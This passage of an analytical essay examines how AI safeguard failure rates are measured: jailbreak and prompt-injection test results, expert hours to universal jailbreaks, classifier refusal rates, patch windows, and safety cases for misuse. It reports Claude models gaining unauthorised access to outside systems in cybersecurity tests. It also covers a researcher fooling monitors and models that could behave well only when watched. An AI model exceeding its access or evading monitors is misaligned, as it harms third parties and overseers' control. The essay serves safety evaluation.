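| Assumption | Success within 1 attempt | Within 15 | Within 100 |
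|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same independent chance | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| 8.5% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| The chance per attempt triples after the first 15, as the attacker learns | 0.6% | 8.5% | 80% |

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. But an attacker can also learn from those failures. Attempts by different people are also connected, because a method that works for one person may work the first time for everyone who copies it.

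A curve showing how attackers' success rate changes with effort would be more informative than the rate at a single level of effort. Gray Swan's results also cover 1 and 10 attempts, and OpenAI plots a longer curve for a separate test in which automated attackers adjust their strategy during a conversation. In that test, the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

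Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from attacks that contestants developed against other systems. The company collected them by April 2026, before OpenAI released Astra or Sol, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an attacker who has studied Astra would succeed. But Gray Swan selected the attacks, and a typical amateur's attempts would probably be weaker. OpenAI says that Astra had its safeguards on but doesn't say whether Sol did, so part of the difference between the two models' results may come from the set-up.

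### How quickly attack tests go out of date

OpenAI's tests of Sol show how much a result depends on the attacks. All four tests below cover prompt injection, although their scenarios differ.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Unit | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Older fixed set, aimed at connected services | Attacks | 0.0% |
| Stronger fixed set, aimed at search and other tools | Attacks | 9.0% |
| GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained | Attempts | 3.8% |
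| Gray Swan's contest attacks | Scenarios, 15 attempts each | 27.0% |

The older fixed set had been a hard test less than a year earlier. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 failed on 35.1% of it, GPT-5.2 on 2.9% and GPT-5.5 on 0%. Newer attackers were still getting through, so anyone who followed only that test would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem. OpenAI has since retired both fixed sets. It reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen to 0.21% with Astra, so this attacker may soon stop being informative as well.

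Developers can partly guard against this by testing with attackers kept out of training. OpenAI did so for half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak test and for the attackers that adapt during a conversation. Astra did better than earlier models on both, which is evidence that it learned to resist more than the attackers it was trained against. But these attackers dated from the same period as the model and had not spent months studying the released product. To measure adversarial drift directly, a developer would have to keep one version of a safeguard unchanged and test it every month against the newest attacks.

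### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Universal jailbreaks matter most for long tasks. OpenAI expects serious misuse in cybersecurity to take dozens or hundreds of turns, and reasons that needing a new jailbreak for every turn would quickly make the attack impractical.

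AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests related to biological misuse and more than seven hours to get the second to do so, about 40 times as long. AISI had not published another trends report by late November 2026.

However, the two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the second, the expert had to invent a new attack. If someone shared that new attack, the next person might also need only minutes. Developers should report the effort of discovering an attack separately from that of reusing one.

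Progress has also been uneven. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and defences were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

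Later results come from cybersecurity, so they don't directly extend the biological trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Real attackers would probably take longer because, unlike AISI's testers, they can't see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies or live classifier labels. Still, these results show no sign of another fortyfold increase.

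Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, a developer needs to report the computing power used as well as the time people spend.

The calculation has to include testers who fail, whatever the unit. Suppose five teams each have up to 40 hours. One succeeds after 6 hours, another after 20, and three never succeed. The two successful teams took 13 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the 120 hours the other teams spent. The five teams worked 146 hours and succeeded twice, or once per 73 hours. A life table that used hours of attack instead of months of use would treat the three unsuccessful teams as censored at 40 hours.

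### Constitutional classifiers

It is easy to make a safeguard harder to attack if it can also refuse harmless requests. A report of attackers' success rate should therefore include how often the safeguard refuses ordinary users' harmless requests. Anthropic has published both figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters it trains using written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

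Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version refused only an additional 0.38% of traffic. Anthropic found it similarly robust, based on synthetic tests rather than another human trial of that length.

The successor works in two stages. As Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a cheap check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives these results for the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

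| Population | Exposure or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | One month, from December 1, 2025 | 0.05% of queries refused |
| Human attackers | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | "High-risk vulnerability discovery rate" of 0.00505 |

The discovery rate is hard to interpret without its unit. If the unit is discoveries per thousand attempts, the rate matches one high-risk discovery in 198,000 attempts, since 1 ÷ 198 is 0.00505. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports in its published abstract that no attack answered all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Both results can be true, because an attack that answered only some of the questions could still be dangerous.

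A single discovery gives only a rough estimate of how often attackers find weaknesses. If they find them at a constant rate, one discovery in 1,736 hours is compatible with anything from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. The rate may also change, because testers learn as they work and the developer may repair the system between rounds.

The refusal figure is more precise but includes correct refusals. At 0.05%, the system refuses 50 of every 100,000 queries. If only one of the 100,000 were a real attempt at serious misuse, at least 49 of the 50 refusals would be mistakes. Someone who sends 20 queries a day would get three or four refusals a year on average, compared with about 28 extra refusals from the 2025 version. A biology student would presumably get far more than someone who uses Claude for spreadsheets. Anthropic measured the rate in a shadow deployment, which records a system's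 decisions on live traffic without acting on them, so users had no reason to rephrase their requests.

These two figures nearly amount to separate reports on each population, but they leave out how often harmful answers reach ordinary users. They should be reported together because safeguards often reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. On a SecureBio test, Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

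### Protected and exposed periods

Once an attack circulates, the effort needed to invent it matters less than how long it keeps working. A simple model divides time into protected periods, when no shared attack works, and exposed periods, when one does. If P is the average length of a protected period and E the average length of an exposed one, then

share of time exposed = E ÷ (P + E).

Suppose a shared weakness appears after every 90 days of protection. If the developer takes 3 days to fix it, an informed attacker who arrives at a random time has a 3 ÷ 93, or about 3%, chance of finding the safeguard open. If the fix takes 30 days, the chance is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. The safeguard is equally hard to break in both cases, so the difference comes only from the speed of repair.

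Attackers who can wait are more likely to succeed. If a safeguard alternates regularly between P protected days and E exposed days, an attacker willing to wait W days will succeed by arriving during an exposed period or up to W days before one. The chance of success is then (E + W) ÷ (P + E).

| Time to fix | Attacker tries once | Attacker waits up to 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 35% |
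| 30 days | 25% | 50% |

The exposed period begins when attackers start sharing the weakness, which may be long before the developer hears of it. A developer that takes 27 days to notice an attack and 3 days to fix it has an exposed period of 30 days, even if it advertises three-day repairs. The median can also mislead, because the share of time exposed depends on the average. If nine weaknesses last 3 days each and a tenth lasts 273, the median is 3 days but the average is 30.

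A system can have several weaknesses at once. If there were five independent kinds of weakness, each open 3% of the time, at least one would be open about 14% of the time. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the exposed period may never end, because the developer can't repair copies that other people already hold.

Attackers also don't always succeed when a safeguard is open. In testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark an attacker could complete using the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. The attacker completed 10.0% of tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. If outsiders had discovered such an attack after release, with the same 90-day cycle, they could have completed an average of 0.3% of the tasks over time if repairs took 3 days, and 2.5% if repairs took 30. These averages exclude any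 successes during protected periods, when attackers have to find their own methods.

To let outsiders make this estimate, a developer would have to publish:

- the earliest known use of each shared weakness
- the dates when the developer learned of it and when the fix reached every affected product
- the success rate while the weakness was open, and the kinds of request it worked on
- the amount of searching that the developer and outsiders did, including searches that found nothing

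Without the last item, readers can't tell a protected period from one in which nobody looked. Even with it, the estimate would be a lower limit, because some attackers keep their methods private. OpenAI describes continuous testing and a rapid-response programme for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but its accounts don't include how many days repairs take.

### What a patch does to the measurement

After a repair, a developer usually tests whether the original attack still works. This test is necessary, but it provides little evidence of resistance to other attacks. The fall from 10.0% to zero for GPT-5.6 applies to one jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported before the launch, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones.

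The tests of Astra show the same difference between old and new attacks. When OpenAI replayed previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, none led to a successful exploit on its benchmark. When it searched for new methods, it found additional jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and then added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A developer that published only the first or last of these results would make its safeguards look stronger than the full set suggests.

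Repairs can also make a published measurement out of date. AISI's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 came from a version that OpenAI then changed. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but according to Transformer, AISI could not properly test that version. The six-hour figure may therefore be too low for the released product, and there is no independent figure to replace it.

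Changes in testing methods cause a similar problem. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 for one measured portion of its testing of Astra. The second figure leaves out the computing used by the attackers, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power. Readers can't tell from these totals which model faced the more demanding test, let alone which is harder to break.

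A developer could get a more consistent series of measurements by giving fresh testers the same number of hours every month, say 100, and recording the time to each new success. It would also need to keep the testers' expertise and access to information roughly constant. Testing the old and new versions of the safeguard with the same teams would help to distinguish a better safeguard from weaker attackers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes a safety case that includes this kind of continuous monitoring and converts attackers' effort into an estimate of risk.

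### Drift without attackers

Failure rates in ordinary use also change as people make new requests and developers adjust their products. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate for the typical category varied more within one GPT-5 release than between releases. But among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, switching models mattered more.

Ordinary requests may still change slowly enough for old conversations to be useful. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. That is a modest loss of accuracy for data two or three years old, and part of it may come from differences between the users. By contrast, the success rate of OpenAI's older set of prompt injections fell from a third to almost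 zero in a single model release.

Changes in what people ask for make the effect of a patch hard to see in live traffic. If harmful replies fall by a third in the week after a patch, the patch may have worked, or people may have asked for different things. For ordinary users, replaying the same conversations through the patched and unpatched versions would show which explanation is right. This would not work for attackers, because they wrote their recorded messages in response to the old safeguard and would have tried something else against the new one.

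## How would a typical-use rate enter a safety case?

A safety case should include both a tolerable number of failures and an explanation of why the measured failure rate will hold in real use, because the rate alone doesn't show whether a system is safe enough to release. The safety case's claim is about a stated setting that includes ordinary use, so a developer with only laboratory evidence has to explain why that evidence applies to ordinary use.

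Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. A full case also states its assumptions and what would reopen it. For a shopping agent that should ask before it spends money, the parts might look like this:

- The claim is that the agent will cause fewer than 1,000 serious losses to its users in a year.
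- The evidence is a count of unwanted purchases in a random sample of last month's orders.
- The argument is the reasoning that leads from that count to the claim, in this case a calculation of how many serious losses a year of use would produce.
- One assumption is that next year's customers will use the agent much as last month's did.
- The developer will reopen the case if it changes the model or if unwanted purchases rise above a stated level.

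Not every safety case needs a failure rate for safeguards. In an inability case, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the developer argues that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards are good enough, which depends on how often they fail.

### A safety case for misuse

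Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of the second kind. Several of them work at AISI. Their imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and claims that with safeguards it adds less risk than some threshold, which could be a number of expected deaths a year. The developer builds the case in four steps:

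1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered.
2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain the answers. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The first team works without real bans, which would interrupt its search, and the developer adds this time to its results.
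4. An "uplift model" converts the total delay into a change in risk, on the theory that many people give up if an attack takes too long.

The model calculates risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards affect only p. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

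p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q.

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk if no assistant existed. (The paper's equation for the second quantity contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has no chance of success before a certain day and a 10% chance from then on. With the unprotected assistant, they take 30 days to get the 90 answers they need, at three a day. Getting past the safeguards adds 60 days.

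| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.06 successful attacks a year. The developer multiplies this by the damage per attack and compares the result with its threshold.

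The red team measured the 60 days, but the 5% is an unmeasured assumption, as are most of the model's inputs. If 10% of novices would persist for 90 days, the added risk would rise from 0.06 to 0.16 successes a year, and more red-teaming would not reveal the error.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team test |
| Time lost to account bans | Red-team test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
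| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant, and requests per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts, time people will spend, damage per success | Expert judgement |

The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

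Testing continues after release. The red team can then use jailbreaks it finds on social media or buys on black markets, and the developer updates the risk estimate with the results. If the risk model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The paper checks whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attacks. The paper describes this kind of safety case as difficult to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

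The uplift model has no input for failures counted in real traffic, although such counts could replace some of its guessed values. Account monitoring could give a minimum number of attempts a year, and logs could show how long people keep trying after a refusal. These figures would cover only the attackers the developer detects, who are probably less skilled than the rest.

### A worked argument for an ordinary safeguard

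A typical-use rate fits more directly into a safety case about a common, limited harm. The earlier shopping agent is an example. Its main safeguard is asking the user to approve each purchase. A failure is any purchase the user did not want, including one they approved without reading. A failure counts as a harm if the user permanently loses more than $100. The numbers in this example are invented.

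The developer decides that up to 1,000 harms a year are tolerable and estimates the actual number as

harms a year = failure rate × exposure × chance that a failure causes harm × margin for drift.

The developer checks a random sample of a million purchases, made through every app that uses the agent, and confirms 20 failures. Earlier tests showed that its checks catch 80% of failures, so the best estimate is 2.5 failures per 100,000 purchases. A count of 20 would still be plausible if the checks confirmed as many as 29 per million on average over the long run. Correcting for missed failures in the same way gives an upper limit of about 3.6 per 100,000. The developer then follows up the 20 failures and finds that one caused harm. That suggests a 5% chance that a failure causes harm, but with only 20 cases the upper limit is about 22%.

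With every input at its best estimate, the agent would cause 250 harms a year. The last column of the table shows how that total changes when one input is set to its cautious value and the others stay the same.

| Input | Best estimate | Cautious value | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-use failure rate | 2.5 per 100,000 | 3.6 per 100,000 | 360 |
| Exposure | 200 million purchases | 240 million purchases | 300 |
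| Chance that a failure causes harm | 5% | 22% | 1,100 |
| Margin for drift | 1 | 1.5 | 375 |

The chance of harm accounts for most of the uncertainty, and it is the only input whose cautious value alone pushes the estimate over the limit of 1,000 harms. With all four cautious values, the estimate is about 2,850 harms, so the developer can't yet support its claim. Checking another million purchases would make the failure rate more precise, but it would find only about 20 more failures to follow up, so it would improve the estimate of the chance of harm only slightly.

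Suppose the developer instead follows up 400 failures and finds that 20 caused harm. The best estimate is still 5%, but the upper limit of the estimate falls to about 7%. The cautious total is roughly 910 harms a year, which is within the limit. To find 400 failures, the developer would have to check about 20 million randomly chosen purchases. Checking mainly purchases that look risky would be quicker, but the developer would have to correct for that selection, since failures on large or unusual orders may cause harm more often.

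The result depends on measuring typical use. If the developer had counted only purchases through apps that set up the approval step correctly, it might have found a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 and predicted 50 harms a year instead of 250. Even the cautious total could still be too low, because each of the two statistical limits has a 5% chance of being too low and the figures for growth and drift are judgements. The limits would be less reliable if a few badly built apps caused most of the failures.

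### Triggers for repair and withdrawal

The developer can run the same calculation backwards to set an alarm. With 240 million purchases a year and a 7% chance that a failure causes harm, the agent would reach 1,000 harms a year at a failure rate of about 6 per 100,000. This calculation omits the margin for drift because the developer will now monitor drift directly. If the developer samples a million purchases each month and its checks catch 80% of failures, that rate would produce about 48 confirmed failures per sample.

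The developer could start repairs when a monthly sample contains 32 confirmed failures and switch off automatic purchases at 48. If the true rate stayed at its original level, chance alone would trigger a repair about once in ten years. If the rate rose to the limit, a monthly sample would contain at least 32 failures about 99% of the time.

The harm from a sudden failure would depend on how quickly the developer responded. In a normal month, 20 million purchases would lead to about 35 harms, again assuming a 7% chance of harm. If a faulty update made failures ten times as common, that would rise to 350 a month. Suppose the developer took a month to notice the fault and another to repair it. There would be 700 harms in those two months and 350 in the other ten, for a total of 1,050. A single faulty update would therefore break the yearly limit, even if monitoring worked as planned. Sampling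 every week would help the developer notice the fault sooner, leaving more time for the repair.

Before the first release, the developer has no real purchases to sample, so it would have to start from a forecast, such as one from a deployment simulation. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a floor of about one in 200,000 messages for OpenAI's simulations. The shopping agent's failure rate is five times that floor, so such a forecast might be usable. But the table's margin of 1.5 would be too small, because OpenAI's worst forecasts were off by a factor of ten. The developer could use a larger margin at first, release the agent to a limited number of customers, and replace the forecast with a measured rate before expanding the release.

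### What existing safety cases leave out

Few published safety cases contain the parts this calculation needs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about how to act on the results. Many studies argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe or setting a numerical limit. The review covers papers available by August 2025, most of them academic and some not about AI, so it describes the research literature better than current company practice.

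Company policies often don't state a tolerable number of harms either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a risk tolerance that stated both the probability and the severity of harm, and every company scored below 25% on it. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. Companies may have stricter limits internally, but outsiders can't check a safety case against those limits without seeing them.

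Test results can support a claim about the tested tasks more strongly than a claim about real use, as an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It said that a model would need both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

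DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, and the reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory or which Google employees would use it. They also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers concluded that product tests can't justify releasing a system capable of severe harm without additional evidence about how the company develops and manages it. Other safety-critical industries already require both kinds of evidence. The reviewers judged the document as a basis for a release decision, but it may have been only a research exercise.

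The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are closer to a real decision, but they are hard to connect to a failure rate. Its section on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) has eight main claims, many of which use terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If a monitoring team counted ten incidents in a month, it could not easily tell whether "somewhat likely" was still right.

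The evaluation group METR reviewed that section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion will probably stop holding as models improve. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

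A second review shows why a safety case needs to state precisely when it should be reopened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is a poor trigger for action if experts with extensive access can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

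### Catastrophic, one-time and hidden failures

The shopping agent's developer can tolerate 1,000 harms a year because each one is small. The same method doesn't work for an attack that could kill thousands of people. Suppose a developer whose system performs 200 million tasks a year accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an attack each year. The failure rate would have to be below one in 2 trillion tasks. By the rule of three, showing this would take 6 trillion tasks without a failure, or 30,000 years of use.

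A developer also can't rely on adjusting its safeguards afterward when a harm is irreversible. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, and that some AI failures might leave no chance to learn. In the misuse safety case, a month was enough time to respond only because the imagined attack took novices a long time.

Deliberate concealment is a different problem because it can make the measured rate wrong by any amount. A model that behaved well whenever it expected monitoring would produce clean samples month after month. Copies of the model might also all misbehave on the same occasion, so millions of harmless tasks would not count as millions of independent tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human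 control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Typical-use rates are still useful for unwanted purchases and harassment, which happen often enough to count and usually do limited damage each time. Searching real records can also help with catastrophic risks by exposing false assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

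Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, and a later search of those revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 0.001 per 100,000. Neither rate matters much here, because a single incident was enough to disprove the assumption that the tests were isolated, and any safety case that relied on that assumption would have needed reopening.

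This kind of search works only if failures leave traces the monitors can find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR's conclusion depends on models still writing their plans where monitors can read them.

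The objection therefore holds for catastrophic and hidden failures. A low average rate is almost no evidence that they won't happen, so a developer has to rely on other evidence, such as tests showing that a model lacks the necessary abilities or that its monitors can catch an expert who tries to evade them. METR also considers it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than a single model at release, since a company may use powerful models internally before the public sees them. Monitoring results should still count in such a safety case, but a year without a recorded failure should raise confidence only slightly, while one failure that the developer had assumed to be impossible should lead to a reassessment of the case.

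## What should a public report say, and who can check it?

A developer can keep most of a safety case private, but the people who buy, build on or regulate its product need some of the numbers. A one-page public form could give them the failure rates and the details needed to interpret those rates. The table below lists twelve entries for such a form, filled in from OpenAI's July 2026 system card for one safeguard, the training that makes GPT-5.6 Sol refuse to write forbidden sexual content.

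| Entry | GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and version | Refusal training in GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Given |
| Configuration | The model alone, without ChatGPT's filters | Given |
| Traffic included and excluded | Past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, except those with images or other media and those of users who withhold their data | Given |
| Definition of a failure | A reply that breaks OpenAI's policy on sexual content | Given |
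| Exposure unit | Turns | Given |
| Grader accuracy | A warning that labels may be imprecise for rare failures, but no figures | Missing |
| Typical-use rate, with interval | Forecast of 0.07% of turns (70 per 100,000), with no interval in the text | Partial |
| Perfect-use rate, with interval | None | Missing |
| Share of use that is correct | None | Missing |
| Stress-test result at a stated effort | 5.2% of replies to challenging prompts, with no attacker effort stated | Partial |
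| Change over time | Forecast rise from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, with no rate after release | Partial |
| Previous forecast against outcome | None, because OpenAI had changed its method | Missing |

The main result is hard to interpret because there are no figures for the grader's accuracy. If the grader caught half of all violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 140 per 100,000 turns instead of 70. A developer could complete this entry by publishing the share of known failures that the grader catches and the number of false alarms per 100,000 acceptable replies.

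The perfect-use rate and the share of correct use matter less for this safeguard, because ChatGPT users can't switch off the model's training. They would matter much more on a form for products that outside developers build on Sol, since those developers can leave out or weaken other safeguards. The model's developer should complete a separate form for each way the model is used.

A form for OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards would have different gaps. The card describes people's efforts to attack them and gives the share of hard cases that the monitor catches. For real traffic, it gives only a comparison: Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, so the form would also need the share of harmless requests they block.

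### Precedents in other fields

Trussell supplemented his table of failure rates with a chart that compares contraceptives by their typical effectiveness, because clients may find it more useful. The chart avoids the misleading order that perfect-use rates can give, but it gives each method a single position, which hides the large differences between groups of users. A similar chart of AI products would be harder to trust because each company writes its own rules about what its models may say, so a failure would not mean the same thing for every product, as pregnancy does for every contraceptive.

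Trussell's table also gives the share of people still using each method after a year, which was 84% for the implant, 67% for the pill and 43% for the male condom. AI developers could likewise report the share of customers who still have an optional safeguard switched on after a year. A strict filter may have a low failure rate among the customers who keep it, yet protect few people because most have switched it off.

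The Reproductive Health Access Project, a US network of healthcare providers, went further and removed perfect-use figures from its patient materials. Its *Contraceptive Pearl* on the subject calls perfect use a theoretical construct that may mislead patients. For example, one perfect-use estimate for the contraceptive injection excludes anyone who had an injection late. The article also argues that the rest of medicine normally reports how well a treatment works among people who take it in everyday life.

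Removing the figures makes the materials simpler and prevents readers from mistaking the best case for their own risk. But someone who never misses a pill has a much lower risk than the typical-use rate suggests, and may reject a suitable method without knowing this. Without separate rates, AI companies would also lose clues to bad configurations. Publishing both rates, with the typical-use rate first, would avoid these losses and still address most of the network's concern.

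In the US, officials have adjusted the laboratory ratings of hearing protectors instead of replacing them. Packages of earplugs and earmuffs carry a noise reduction rating in decibels, based on laboratory tests in which people wear the device properly, but workers usually get less protection. In 1998 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, recommended subtracting 25% from the rating for earmuffs, 50% for foam earplugs and 70% for other earplugs. Foam earplugs rated at 30 decibels would then count as 15, and earmuffs rated at 24 would count as 18, so the earmuffs would rank higher.

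The discount gave employers a more realistic number without requiring measurements in every workplace. But the laboratory rating stayed on the package, and an average discount can't show how well an earplug fits a particular worker. The agency now recommends testing the fit on each person. A fixed discount would work even less well for AI safeguards, because the ratio of GPT-5.4's failure rate on hard prompts to its failure rate in production varied by a factor of 20 across policy categories.

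YouTube and Meta already publish figures similar to a typical-use rate. YouTube's "violative view rate" is the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Reviewers check a random sample of views, so the estimate includes videos that automated systems missed. The rate was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. Meta calls its version "prevalence" and estimated that hate speech received 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020.

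These rates are more informative than the number of posts a company removes, which can rise because enforcement has improved or because people are posting more forbidden material. Auditors can also check them. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for late 2021 and found them fairly stated, but it was checking Meta's calculations under Meta's own rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer do. Prevalence could therefore fall even if people see the same posts.

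### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their conversations released with identifying details removed. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, tests whether replaying these conversations gives realistic failure rates for newer models.

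They drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with those in production, which they had estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. Both sets of rates are system-level.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. That is surprisingly accurate given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. The method also detected newer faults. For example, GPT-5.1 used its search tool as a calculator about as often in the replay as in production, even though WildChat predates the model.

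An error of this size limits what outsiders can check. Suppose a company reports 70 failures per 100,000 turns for its whole system. An outside replay could give anything from about 6 to 770 without being unusually inaccurate. If it gave 5,000, the company would need to explain the difference. But replays can't show whether a reported rise from 50 to 70 is real. They can give some idea of which models are worse. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

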